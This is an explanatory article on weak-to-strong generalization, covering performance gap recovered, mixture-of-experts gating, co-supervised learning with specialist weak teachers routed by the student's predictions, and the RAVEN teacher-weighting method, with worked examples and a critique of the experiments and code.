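# Supervising a strong AI model with several specialist weak teachers and a rule for choosing among them

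## Training a strong model on weak labels, and why specialists might help

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model (the strong student) is trained on the answers of a less capable model or person (the weak teacher) and becomes better at the task than the teacher. The teacher's answers, some of them wrong, are called weak labels. In the simplest setup, one teacher labels every training example. Another setup uses several specialist teachers, each competent in only part of the task, and a rule for choosing whose label to trust on each example. Whether the student benefits from using specialists depends on how good they are and how often the rule picks the right one.

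### The weak-to-strong experiment

Interest in weak teachers comes from the way companies train AI assistants. People compare a model's responses, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety. Nobody could test human supervision of such a model at the time, so the OpenAI team ran an analogous experiment, with a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

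They took a small pretrained model (one that had already learned from a large amount of general text), trained it further on correct labels for a task, and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large pretrained model on those weak labels. For comparison, they separately trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling, roughly the best score it could reach if no label were wrong.

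Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three scores into one number:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 50%, the student 62% and the ceiling is 70%. The gap is 20 points and the student has closed 12 of them, so PGR is 0.6. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR needs careful interpretation when a scheme replaces one teacher with several, because the teacher's score appears in both its numerator and its denominator. A better teacher raises the baseline, so PGR can fall even if the student's score doesn't change.

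With a single teacher, results varied widely by task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. PGR there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This matters because reward models are central to the training procedure that prompted the research.

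The student is trained on the teacher's labels, errors included, so a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues proposed that the student can do better because pretraining has already given it a good internal representation of the task, which the weak labels only have to draw out. In support of this, larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Students still imitated their teachers a good deal, often agreeing with the teacher on noticeably more examples than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 60% of examples and the student agrees with it on 75%, the two must share mistakes on at least 15%.

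An extra training term reduced this copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though on certain datasets it had little effect or did some harm. Adding more weak labels does not always help either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a linear regression case where the student beats the teacher only within an intermediate range of label counts, because too few labels carry too little signal and too many let the student learn the teacher's noise.

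Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why real superhuman models could be harder to supervise than the models that stood in for them in the experiments. A future model will probably have learned a lot about how people answer questions, including their mistakes, so it would more easily end up imitating a human teacher. And today's pretraining text already contains examples of human-level performance on these tasks, but it may contain no examples of superhuman performance for the labels to draw out.

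Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference task where two human researchers had reached 0.23. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but brought no significant gain at production scale. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap. Some newer methods, including *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), train the student on its own outputs with guidance from a small expert in one domain.

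### From one generalist to several specialists

How well a weak teacher can supervise a strong student depends heavily on the gap between them. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) retrained the final layer of an old image classifier for varying numbers of steps to produce teachers of different quality, then used each to supervise a much stronger vision model. PGR was substantial when the teacher's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the teacher got worse.

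The problem assumes that nobody has a better teacher for the entire task, but there may well be better teachers for parts of it. A generalist teacher is a single weak teacher trained on, and used for, everything. A specialist teacher is trained on, or competent in, only one part, called its domain, which can be a kind of input or a set of answer classes. For example, a small network that only has to distinguish ten kinds of animal can use all its limited capacity for those ten. Human experts already divide work this way, as cardiologists and tax lawyers do.

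Some theory supports using narrow teachers. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for small two-layer networks that a weak model specialized in one task can draw out the strong model's latent ability in that task while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Their proof assumes that nearly all the training inputs belong to the specialist's own task, so using several specialists on a mixed set of examples would require sorting the examples by task first.

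Voting, the familiar way to combine several opinions, works well when most voters are right and their mistakes are independent. For example, if three such teachers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. Specialists don't meet this condition, because most of them can be wrong on the same question. If eight teachers are each trained on a different school subject, and only the chemistry teacher gets a multiple-choice chemistry question right, seven of the eight votes are wrong. Blind guesses might scatter over the options, but if all seven choose the same plausible wrong option, the correct label loses by seven to one. Where each specialist can name only the classes in its own domain, the eight teachers give eight different answers and there is no majority.

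Routing replaces the vote with a rule that picks one teacher, or a weighted mix of teachers, for each example. The student trains on the result. In the chemistry case, a good rule gives the chemistry teacher all the weight and ignores the other seven, even if they agree with one another. However, the rule can be wrong and favor a teacher whose label is incorrect.

Oracle routing removes that source of error by using each example's true domain to send it to the matching specialist. Nobody could count on knowing the true domains in practice, but the comparison helps explain a disappointing result. If the student does badly even with oracle routing, better routing by domain will not fix the problem, and the fault lies in the specialists or in how the student uses their labels. Oracle routing falls slightly short of the best possible routing, because a specialist from another domain is occasionally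 right where the matching one is wrong.

### The classical gate, and what it needs

Machine learning has had a standard way to learn a routing rule for over thirty years, the mixture of experts. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, designed it to cure interference: when one network trains on several subtasks, weight changes that help one can spoil another. They used several small expert networks and added a gating network, or gate, which reads the input and gives each expert a weight. The weights are positive and sum to one. Training then reduces the weighted error

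E = Σᵢ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is the gate's weight for expert i, oᵢ is that expert's output and d is the desired output. If an expert's error on a case is smaller than the weighted average, the gate gives it more responsibility for such cases, and if the error is larger, less. (For their simulations they used a logarithmic variant, which adapts the best-fitting expert fastest.)

They tested the mixtures on recognizing four vowels spoken by 75 speakers, and each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. They did not set the division of work in advance. In the run they describe in detail, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, while two others learned to separate the remaining pair. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as ordinary networks of about equal size, but trained in roughly half as many passes through the data.

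Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, arranged the gates in a tree. The top gate divides the inputs into broad regions, lower gates divide those further, and the experts sit at the leaves. They trained the tree with expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for problems in which a useful variable is missing from the data. Here the missing variable is which expert should answer for each example. If it were known, the problem would split into easy pieces, fitting each expert to its own examples and fitting the gates to predict the assignment. Because it is unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating the assignment and refitting the experts and gates.

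The guessing step computes, for each example, how responsible each expert is. With a single gate the formula is

hᵢ = gᵢ Pᵢ(y) / Σⱼ gⱼ Pⱼ(y)

Here gᵢ is the gate's weight for expert i, which depends only on the input, and Pᵢ(y) is the probability that expert i gives to the true output y. Suppose the gate initially gives two experts a weight of 0.5 each, the true label is "cat", and expert A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 while expert B gives it 0.1. Then A's responsibility is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. In the refitting step, each expert trains on the examples weighted by its responsibility for them, and the gate trains to predict the responsibilities from the input, so it will give A more weight on similar inputs. A round can never make the training data less probable under the model, and in practice the process settles at a local optimum.

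Without the true label y, the formula can't be computed, so the gate has no training target. Expert A still answers "cat", expert B still answers "dog", and the gate still gives each a weight of 0.5. Using the majority's answer as y would train the gate to favour whichever teacher agrees with the majority, which amounts to voting again. Assuming a large supply of true labels would not help much either, because anyone who had one could train the student on it directly, without the teachers. A small supply is more interesting, because the gate only has to tell domains apart, which may take far fewer examples than learning the task itself.

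Another approach is to estimate the missing label. Liu and Alahi use the student's own latest predictions as the estimate. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a related method that the agents found for a single teacher. It treats the true label as the missing variable, estimates it from the weak label and the strong model's own preferences, trains the student on the estimate, and repeats. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on small models. With Claude Sonnet 4 it gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise, and the team traced the failure to the base model's preferences, which were too faint to correct the weak labels. Such estimates can help only where the strong model already favors the correct label.

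A second difference from the classical scheme is that the teachers are fixed. In a mixture of experts, an expert that receives an example also learns from it, so a poor early division of the work can improve as the experts and gate adapt to each other. Liu and Alahi argue that in the alignment setting the experts can hardly improve and come with whatever specialities they already have. A misrouted example therefore affects only the student, usually by putting a wrong label in the training set. No routing rule can make up for an area that none of the specialists covers.

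### How often the routing must be right

Routing pays only if the labels it produces are better than those the generalist would have given. The condition is easy to derive. Let a be a specialist's accuracy inside its own domain, b its accuracy outside it, and g the generalist's accuracy over the whole task. If the rule picks the right specialist for a fraction r of the examples, the accuracy of the routed labels is

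r·a + (1 − r)·b

Set this greater than g and solve for r, with a larger than b:

r > (g − b) / (a − b)

Suppose each specialist is right 80% of the time in its own domain and 30% of the time elsewhere, while a generalist is right 60% of the time. The specialists' labels will be more accurate than the generalist's only if the routing rule picks the right specialist more than (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 60% of the time. A rule that is right 90% of the time would give labels that are 75% accurate, compared with 80% for perfect routing.

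Routing must be more accurate in a second case, where the specialists score 70% in their own domains and zero elsewhere, and the generalist scores 55%. A score of zero is realistic when each specialist can name only its own classes. For example, a dog-breed specialist will label a photograph of a truck as a breed of dog. To beat the generalist, routing must now be right more than about 79% of the time (0.55 / 0.7). Routing that is right 90% of the time gives labels that are 63% accurate, only eight points better than the generalist's. Picking at random among eight specialists would be right 12.5% of the time, far below the threshold in both cases.

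Under the same condition, the largest share of examples that the rule can misroute is (a − g) / (a − b), the specialist's advantage over the generalist divided by the accuracy lost when an example goes to the wrong specialist. This limit is 40% in the earlier case and about 21% in the harsher one. If the specialists are no better than the generalist in their own domains, the limit is zero, and even perfect routing is not worthwhile.

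The formula uses averages and assumes that routing mistakes are spread evenly over the examples, which is probably not true. A rule is most likely to confuse similar domains, where the wrong specialist may still be partly competent. It may also misroute unusual examples that the right specialist would have got wrong too. In both cases, mistakes would do less harm than the formula implies. But a rule that made mistakes mainly on examples that are easy for its specialists would need to be right more often than the threshold suggests.

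The accuracy of the labels does not necessarily determine how good the student becomes. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) proved that, in a simplified linear setting, a student can approach perfect accuracy by training on a large number of labels that are barely more accurate than coin flips.

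## Co-supervised learning: the student's own predictions choose the teacher

Liu and Alahi found that PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. This is a bad sign for supervising future models, because human judgment will probably improve little while the models keep getting better. In February 2024, they proposed narrowing the gap with several specialist teachers, a method they called co-supervised learning. It uses the student's latest predictions to choose among the teachers, instead of the true labels that a classical gate needs.

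Choosing a teacher takes less knowledge than naming the answer, so the student may choose well even though it has learned from weak labels and makes many mistakes. A person who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart can still see that a dog expert should answer the question.

### The algorithm

The teachers form a tree with one generalist at the top. The next level splits the whole task among a few specialists, and each level below that has more specialists with narrower domains. In the main experiment, the levels had one, two, four and eight teachers. Narrower specialists can be more accurate, but having more of them makes it harder to pick the right one.

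For a tree with two levels of specialists, the probability that the teachers together give to an answer y for an input x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z₁ | x) Σ p(z₂ | x, z₁) p(y | x, z₂)

where z₁ is the branch to which the input belongs on the upper level, z₂ is the specialist on the lower level, and the sums run over all the branches and specialists. Nobody knows the right branch or the right answer, so Liu and Alahi turned to a procedure like EM. It works down the tree:

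1. The generalist labels all the training examples and the student trains on these labels, as in ordinary weak-to-strong training.
2. The student predicts an answer for every training example.
3. The specialists on the next level label the examples, and the routing rule uses the student's predictions to select one specialist's label for each example.
4. A filter removes labels that are probably wrong.
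5. The student trains on the remaining labels. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with the next level of specialists.

In step 3, specialist i receives the weight

hᵢ = gᵢ Pᵢ(ŷ) / Σⱼ gⱼ Pⱼ(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the student's prediction, Pᵢ(ŷ) is the probability that specialist i assigns to that prediction, and gᵢ is the probability that the example belongs to specialist i's domain, judged from the input alone. This is Jordan and Jacobs's formula for an expert's responsibility, with ŷ in place of the true label. A separate domain classifier can supply gᵢ, or gᵢ can be the same for every specialist. If the domains don't overlap, the rule assigns the example only to the specialist with the highest weight.

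The student then trains on the chosen specialist's answer, which can differ from ŷ. If the two always matched, the student would only be relearning its own predictions.

Unlike ordinary EM, co-supervised learning assigns the examples and trains the student only once per level, and the final student never reassigns the examples. Each round also starts with a partly new student. The student is a large pretrained image model, which stays fixed, with one trainable layer on top. The code accompanying Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition* (2024) trains that layer from scratch each round, so only the predictions pass from one round to the next.

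### Following one image through the rule

The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 numbered classes, all listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The published code assigns each specialist a block of consecutively numbered classes. With eight specialists, the first covers classes 0 to 124, the second 125 to 249, and so on.

Suppose a photograph shows a Norwich terrier (class 186), but the student predicts a Norfolk terrier (class 185), a very similar breed. Both classes belong to the specialist for classes 125 to 249, which also covers storks, whales and most of the other dogs. Say that this specialist gives "Norwich terrier" a probability of 0.6 and "Norfolk terrier" 0.3. The other seven specialists never trained on terriers, so each gives "Norfolk terrier" only 0.001. If gᵢ is the same for all eight, the dog specialist's weight is 0.3 / (0.3 +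 7 × 0.001), or about 0.98, and the rule chooses it. Its label is the class it finds most likely, "Norwich terrier", which is correct. The student's answer was wrong but close enough to find the teacher with the right one. (The code takes a shortcut with the same result: it looks up which specialist's range contains the student's predicted class.)

The rule fails when the student confuses two classes that belong to different specialists. A malamute (class 249) looks much like a Siberian husky (class 250). With two specialists, both breeds fall in the same domain, but with four or eight they fall in different ones. If the student then mistakes a malamute for a husky, the rule sends the photograph to a specialist that has never learned the malamute class. That specialist's answer will be wrong, and will most likely be "Siberian husky".

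A later round can correct such a mistake, because the code chooses again from all the specialists on each level. But the student makes its predictions on the same photographs it has just trained on. If it has learned the label "Siberian husky" for this photograph, it will probably predict a husky again. The generalist's mistakes can persist in the same way, because the student learns them in the first round and its predictions then determine the choice of specialist. The code contains a disabled line that would route by the previous teacher's label instead of the student's prediction. Comparing the two methods would have shown how much the student's own knowledge adds, but Liu and Alahi do not report such a comparison.

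The numbering of the classes matters too. ImageNet lists most animals in groups of related species, but the objects that follow are in roughly alphabetical order, so some specialists have very mixed domains. One covers everything from the colobus monkey to the meat cleaver. Similar objects can also go to different specialists, as the taxi (class 468) and the convertible (class 511) do even when there are only two specialists. Human specialists divide their work by subject, so the things a student confuses would more often belong to the same person. Routing by the student's guess might therefore work better with human specialists than it did on ImageNet, although a specialist whose classes all look alike also has a harder job.

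### Removing doubtful labels

Even the right specialist makes mistakes, and some images will be too hard for every specialist. Leaving such examples out is usually better than training on wrong labels. A common method compares each label with the student's prediction and removes the labels that disagree most. The number to remove depends on how many labels are wrong, which is hard to know. Liu and Alahi found that existing estimates of this number were far from what they observed with weak teachers, and they attribute the gap to the assumption that models or examples are independent of each other.

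They chose to rely on agreement between models instead. For each specialist they train a local student, a version of the strong model that learns from that specialist alone. The global student learns from the whole group. A label then has to pass two checks:

- **Teacher-student consistency:** the specialist's label must agree with the local student's prediction.
- **Local-global consistency:** the local student's prediction must agree with the global student's prediction.

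In the experiments, an answer only had to be among the three classes that the student ranked most likely to count as agreeing with the student. A filter that accepted only the student's top choice would defeat the purpose of having specialists, because it would keep only labels that the student already predicted. In the terrier example, the student's top choice was "Norfolk terrier", so this filter would reject the correct label, "Norwich terrier". The top-three test keeps "Norwich terrier" if it is the student's second or third choice, but it still removes a correct label that the student ranks lower.

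Neither check reliably catches a mistake that the teachers and students share. When the misrouted malamute gets the label "Siberian husky", that label matches the global student's prediction. If the local student, which has learned only from the husky specialist, also predicts "Siberian husky", the wrong label passes both checks.

The published code, which Liu and Alahi describe as a minimal version, has a simpler filter without local students. It compares each chosen label with the global student's prediction from the previous round, and it uses the top-three test only to decide how many labels to keep. If 80% of the labels are among the student's top three choices, the code ranks all the labels by the probability the student gives them and keeps the highest 80%. It can therefore keep a label that failed the test and drop one that passed. For example, suppose the student gives 97% to one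 class and 1% to the specialist's label, which is its third choice. On another image, the specialist's label is the student's fourth choice, with 15%. The top-three test would keep the first label and remove the second, but the code ranks the second higher.

After filtering, the code makes more passes through the data so that the student trains for about as many steps as before. If 80% of the labels remain, it makes 25 passes instead of 20. The only disadvantage of training on fewer examples is therefore that the student sees less variety.

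### The ImageNet experiment

Liu and Alahi followed the design that Burns and colleagues used for images. The teachers used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the student used DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a far stronger model trained on unlabeled images. Liu and Alahi kept both networks fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of each, called the head, to predict the classes. To keep the teachers weak, they trained the teachers' heads for just one epoch, or one pass through the training data.

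The teachers trained on the ImageNet training set, which has 1,281,167 images according to Hugging Face. The student trained on 40,000 other images, about 40 per class, labeled by the teachers, and was tested on another 10,000. The specialists on each level divided the classes evenly, so two specialists had 500 classes each, four had 250 and eight had 125.

Liu and Alahi ran the experiment with both hard labels, which name a single class, and soft labels, which give a probability for every class. Soft labels carry extra information, such as which classes look similar. This information can help a student even if the teacher is weak, but it cannot explain a gain that also appears with hard labels.

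Under oracle routing, label accuracy rose by more than five percentage points each time the number of specialists doubled, for a total gain of more than 15 points from one generalist to eight specialists. The student-based rule achieved about two thirds of this gain, or roughly ten points. The increase showed no sign of levelling off at eight specialists, so using more might have raised accuracy further.

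Liu and Alahi do not report how often the rule chose the right specialist, but this share, r, can be roughly estimated. If a is the specialists' accuracy in their own domains, the accuracy of the routed labels is r·a, because an ImageNet specialist is practically always wrong outside its domain. Suppose the generalist is right 40% of the time. Oracle routing would then give about 55% and the student-based rule about 50%, so r would be about 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%. The specialists would have beaten the generalist with any r above 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. The true r is probably lower than 91%, because the images that the student misroutes tend to be hard, and the right specialist would also have mislabeled many of them.

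More accurate labels also produced a better student. A student trained on filtered labels from eight specialists had a PGR more than 15% higher than one trained with the generalist, for both hard and soft labels.

### How large the gain is

The 15% gain could be 15 percentage points or a relative increase of 15%. If the student recovered 40% of the gap with the generalist, the first would bring it to 55% and the second to 46%. The published code suggests percentage points. Its plotting script multiplies PGR by 100 and draws it on a percent axis, so the difference between two bars is in points. Liu and Alahi's description of the gain as one "in performance gap recovery" also fits this reading.

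The script always uses the single generalist's accuracy as the baseline for PGR and fixes the ceiling at 74%, so any rise in PGR comes from a better student. If the generalist's accuracy were 40%, the gap would be 34 points, and 15 points of PGR would equal about five points of student accuracy. On the same assumption, the labels would have improved by about ten points, so the student would have improved by roughly half as much as the labels.

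The fixed ceiling of 74% is less convincing as a measurement, because the script does not measure a new ceiling for DINOv2. Liu and Alahi give the same figure for their earlier experiment on teacher quality, where the student used the original DINO model. If DINOv2's true ceiling were 80%, the gain in this example would shrink from 15 points to about 13, but the specialists would still do better.

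Other details make the exact size of the gain uncertain. The code scores each student by its best test accuracy over all epochs, but the best epoch can't be identified without true labels. This probably raises all the scores, and filtered students have slightly more epochs to choose from. The results are averages over three random seeds, but in the code the seed only decides which images go into the training and test sets. Every run uses the same teachers, so the averages show little about how much the results would vary with new teachers. The plotting script also copies its error bars from the students taught by the generalist, so the bars do not show the variation among students taught by specialists.

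The code may not reproduce the paper's experiment exactly, either. Its scripts use ViT-S/14, a smaller version of DINOv2. They also load teacher heads saved after 1,000 batches of 256 images, about a fifth of an epoch, whereas the paper describes training for a full epoch.

### Was it specialization?

Liu and Alahi compared their method only with a single generalist, not with an equally large team of generalists, although averaging several models often beats using one. In this experiment, however, a team of generalists would probably have gained little. All the heads are linear layers on the same fixed AlexNet features, and generalist heads would also share training data, so they would make very similar mistakes.

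A more serious concern is that the specialists together get more training than the generalist. Liu and Alahi write that they created the specialists by partitioning the training set by class. If each specialist had made one pass through its own part, all eight together would have seen as many images as the generalist. But in the published code, each specialist draws as many images as the generalist, all from its own classes, so with eight specialists each class gets eight times as much training. The complete run has 15 heads across its four levels and so uses 15 times as much teacher training as the generalist alone.

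Liu and Alahi's experiment on teacher quality showed that extra training helps a generalist too, so part of the 15-point rise in label accuracy could be due to training time. A generalist trained for eight times as many steps would have been a fairer comparison for the eight specialists.

Routing also narrows the possible answers, which would help even a teacher without specialist knowledge. Suppose a generalist sees a convertible and gives "taxi" a probability of 0.5 and "convertible" 0.4. Restricting the choice to the group of classes from 500 to 624 excludes "taxi" and makes "convertible" the most likely answer. Oracle routing supplies the correct group, and the student's prediction supplies a less reliable one. Liu and Alahi could have measured how much this helps by letting the student choose the group and taking the generalist's most likely class within it. If this had worked nearly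 as well as the eight specialists, the benefit would have come mainly from combining the student's knowledge with the teacher's.

Specialization itself may still help. A linear head has a separate set of weights for each class, so dividing the classes among eight heads gives no class more weights than before. But each set now has to distinguish its class from only 124 others, instead of 999 in the generalist, so it can be fitted to the differences that matter within the domain. The experiment does not separate this effect from those of longer training and an easier question.

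The headline gain of more than 15 points comes from both using eight specialists and filtering their labels. Liu and Alahi report that more accurate teachers led to better students and that filtering helped in every setting they tried, but they do not quantify how much each added. The generalist's labels were not filtered, because the code filters only when a level has more than one teacher. The student could filter a generalist's labels too, by training on them once, discarding those that disagree most with its predictions, and training again. A comparison with that version would have shown how much the specialists add beyond the filter.

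### Dividing the work by style

The other experiment used DomainNet, which has pictures of the same kinds of objects in six styles: clip art, quick drawings, sketches, infographics, paintings and photographs. At the first level of specialization, one specialist covered the clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and another covered the infographics, paintings and photographs. At the next level, each style had its own specialist. The student trained on 80,000 images, and Liu and Alahi tested it on another 20,000.

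With six specialists and filtering, PGR was 17 points higher than with the generalist for hard labels and 14 points higher for soft labels. Much of the improvement came from increasing the number of specialists from two to six, particularly when the labels were filtered. Liu and Alahi suggest that having more specialists also gives the filter more information. The published code lists the DomainNet version only as "coming soon", so readers can't use it to check how they routed the DomainNet images.

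On ImageNet, a wrong prediction still leads to the right teacher if the predicted class is in the right group. DomainNet's specialists each cover every class, so a prediction such as "guitar" gives no direct clue about whether the picture is a sketch or a photograph. The rule can only select a specialist by whether its label matches the prediction.

Suppose the picture is a sketch of a violin and the student predicts "guitar". The sketch specialist gives "violin" a probability of 0.7 and "guitar" 0.2. The photograph specialist, which has never trained on sketches, gives "guitar" 0.5 and "violin" 0.3. If gᵢ is the same for every specialist, the rule ranks the photograph specialist higher, and that specialist's label, "guitar", repeats the student's mistake. The more specialists there are, the more likely it is that at least one shares the mistake.

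A domain classifier could prevent this, because recognizing that an image is a sketch doesn't require knowing what it shows. If the classifier gives the sketch domain a probability of 0.8 and the photograph domain 0.05, the sketch specialist's score becomes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the photograph specialist's becomes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The rule then chooses the sketch specialist, and the student gets the correct label. Liu and Alahi mention a domain classifier and equal weights as options, but don't specify which they used for DomainNet.

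If Liu and Alahi used equal weights, the chosen labels would often have matched what the student already predicted. Training on those labels could still help, as the confidence term of Burns and colleagues did. But a generalist teacher combined with such a term might then have produced much of the same gain, and Liu and Alahi compared their method only with plain training on the generalist's labels, not with this combination. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues later tested this multi-domain version against a wider range of methods in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025).

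### Beyond images

Both experiments test image classification. Liu and Alahi say they do not know whether the results apply to language understanding, generative models or reward modeling. On a personal website, Liu calls the work "preliminary research".

Reward modeling would be a hard case for the routing rule. Predicting which of two responses a person prefers involves only two possible labels, so the student cannot get the exact answer wrong but the broader group right. If the student predicts response A and gᵢ is the same for every specialist, the rule selects the specialist that gives A the highest probability. The label can then be B only if every specialist gives B the higher probability. For a single accurate specialist to override the student's prediction, the rule would need another indication of the domain, such as the topic of the prompt.

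## RAVEN: learned weights over teachers, and a second test of co-supervision

In October 2025, Jeon and colleagues compared specialist teachers with a team of generalists, which Liu and Alahi had not done. They also proposed a rival method, RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg), which learns one weight for each teacher and uses the same weights for every example, rather than routing examples individually.

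### Teachers facing unfamiliar data

Burns and colleagues drew the teacher's and the student's training data from the same source. In practice, people may have to judge material that is new to them as well as difficult. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

Weak-to-strong generalization can fail altogether on unfamiliar data. The team trained AlexNet teachers on ImageNet and had them label ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and frost. For 11 of them, the student was less accurate than its teacher, so PGR was negative.

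Unfamiliar data also widens the differences in accuracy between similar teachers. The team trained copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point of training. On familiar data, the copies' accuracies were within roughly two percentage points of each other. On photographs from wildlife cameras that none of them had seen, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Finding the best copy can therefore matter a great deal.

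### How RAVEN learns the weights

RAVEN adds up the teachers' probabilities for each class, multiplied by their weights, and trains the student on the result. The weights are positive and sum to one. For each batch of examples, RAVEN adjusts the student to fit the mixed labels better, and it adjusts the weights so that the mixed labels fit the student better. The teachers themselves never change. For images, the quantity that both adjustments reduce is

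L = Σᵢ θᵢ Cᵢ

where θᵢ is the weight of teacher i and Cᵢ is the average cross-entropy between that teacher's labels and the student's predictions. Cross-entropy is low when the student gives a high probability to the classes that the teacher favors. Each step subtracts an amount proportional to Cᵢ from the teacher's weight, and RAVEN then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one.

Suppose three teachers start with a weight of one third each, and their values of C are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the weights fall to 0.283, 0.243 and 0.233, and rescaling turns them into 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31. The teacher that agrees most with the student has gained weight at the expense of the others. (The actual steps were at least a hundred times smaller.)

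If the student stopped changing, giving all the weight to the teacher with the lowest C would always minimize the loss. RAVEN uses a mixture only because the weights change slowly while the student is still learning. Jeon and colleagues found that late in training the student often relied mainly on the best teacher.

The rule weights teachers by how well they match the student and doesn't measure their accuracy directly. This causes trouble early in training, when the student's predictions are still poor. One teacher will happen to match the student more closely than the others, so RAVEN gives it more weight, the student learns more from its labels, and the two become more alike. The loss falls, but only because the favored teacher agrees with the student's early predictions.

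To prevent this shortcut, RAVEN begins with a warm-up in which the weights stay equal and the student trains only on examples where all the teachers give the same answer. On these examples it hardly matters which teacher the student follows, and the shared answer is more likely to be right than a disputed one. The warm-up takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training, whichever gives the lowest loss on a validation set. After the warm-up, RAVEN adds the remaining examples and starts to adjust the weights.

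The rule also favors confident teachers. Suppose the student gives "deer" a probability of 0.9 and two other animals 0.05 each. A teacher that gives "deer" a probability of 1 has a cross-entropy of about 0.1. A teacher that gives "deer" 0.6 and the other two animals 0.2 each has about 1.3, although its top answer is the same. An overconfident teacher can therefore get more weight than a less confident one that is right just as often.

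### What each part adds

The main experiments used three image collections from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models on data from new places or times. In iWildCam, the model identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras. In Camelyon17, it decides whether tissue samples from several hospitals contain a tumor. In FMoW, it sorts satellite images from different years by type of building or land use.

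The teachers were AlexNet models trained on each collection's usual training set. The student was a DINO vision model with a trainable linear layer on top. Its training and test images both came from new cameras, a new hospital or later years.

A student with one teacher had an average PGR of 1.80%, and a student with three equally weighted teachers had 10.39%. Learning the weights raised PGR more than the warm-up did. Adding only the warm-up brought it to 10.67%, adding only learned weights brought it to 14.28%, and the full RAVEN method, which uses both, reached 16.09%. On FMoW, the full method did slightly worse than the version without a warm-up.

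The largest gain came from averaging three teachers instead of using one. Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN's further gain as a 55% improvement, which is a relative figure. The absolute gain is 5.7 points of PGR, or a little over two points of accuracy.

RAVEN did about as well as training on the best teacher alone. In each run, the team used true labels to pick the most accurate of the three teachers and trained a student on only that teacher. These students averaged a PGR of 15.00%, against 16.09% for RAVEN. In most runs, RAVEN also gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight. When it did not, the teachers' accuracies tended to differ more than usual, so the choice of teacher mattered more. On Camelyon17, for example, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.9 points in the runs where RAVEN missed the best teacher and 3.4 points in the others.

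RAVEN also worked for preferences. Three small reward models trained to judge helpfulness supervised a larger language model on harmlessness, and GPT-4o judged the results. PGR was 21.79% with one teacher, 40.64% with equal weights and 58.94% with RAVEN. The team left co-supervised learning out of this experiment because it considered that method unsuited to the task.

### Co-supervised learning on new images

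For the classification tasks, Jeon and colleagues adapted the version of co-supervised learning that Liu and Alahi used for pictures in different styles. The generalist trained on all the cameras, hospitals or years, while the first specialists trained on half of them and later specialists on even fewer. For each example, the student again trained on whichever specialist's label agreed most with the student's previous prediction.

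This took seven teachers for iWildCam and FMoW and five for Camelyon17. The team therefore also ran RAVEN with the same numbers of teachers, though RAVEN's were all generalists with different random seeds. Except in its last column, the table gives the student's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average accuracy | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
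| Single teacher | 46.8 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 1.80 |
| Plain ensemble, 3 teachers | 49.4 | 72.2 | 27.5 | 49.7 | 10.39 |
| Co-supervision, 5 or 7 teachers | 49.8 | 70.0 | 28.7 | 49.5 | 12.47 |
| RAVEN, 3 teachers | 52.8 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 52.0 | 16.09 |
| RAVEN, 5 or 7 teachers | 55.5 | 73.5 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 19.27 |
| Student with true labels | 94.8 | 97.9 | 59.7 | 84.1 | 100 |

Co-supervision clearly beat a single teacher on these images. Its advantage over a plain ensemble is doubtful, because it had a higher PGR but a slightly lower average accuracy. RAVEN beat both, but even with its larger teams it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

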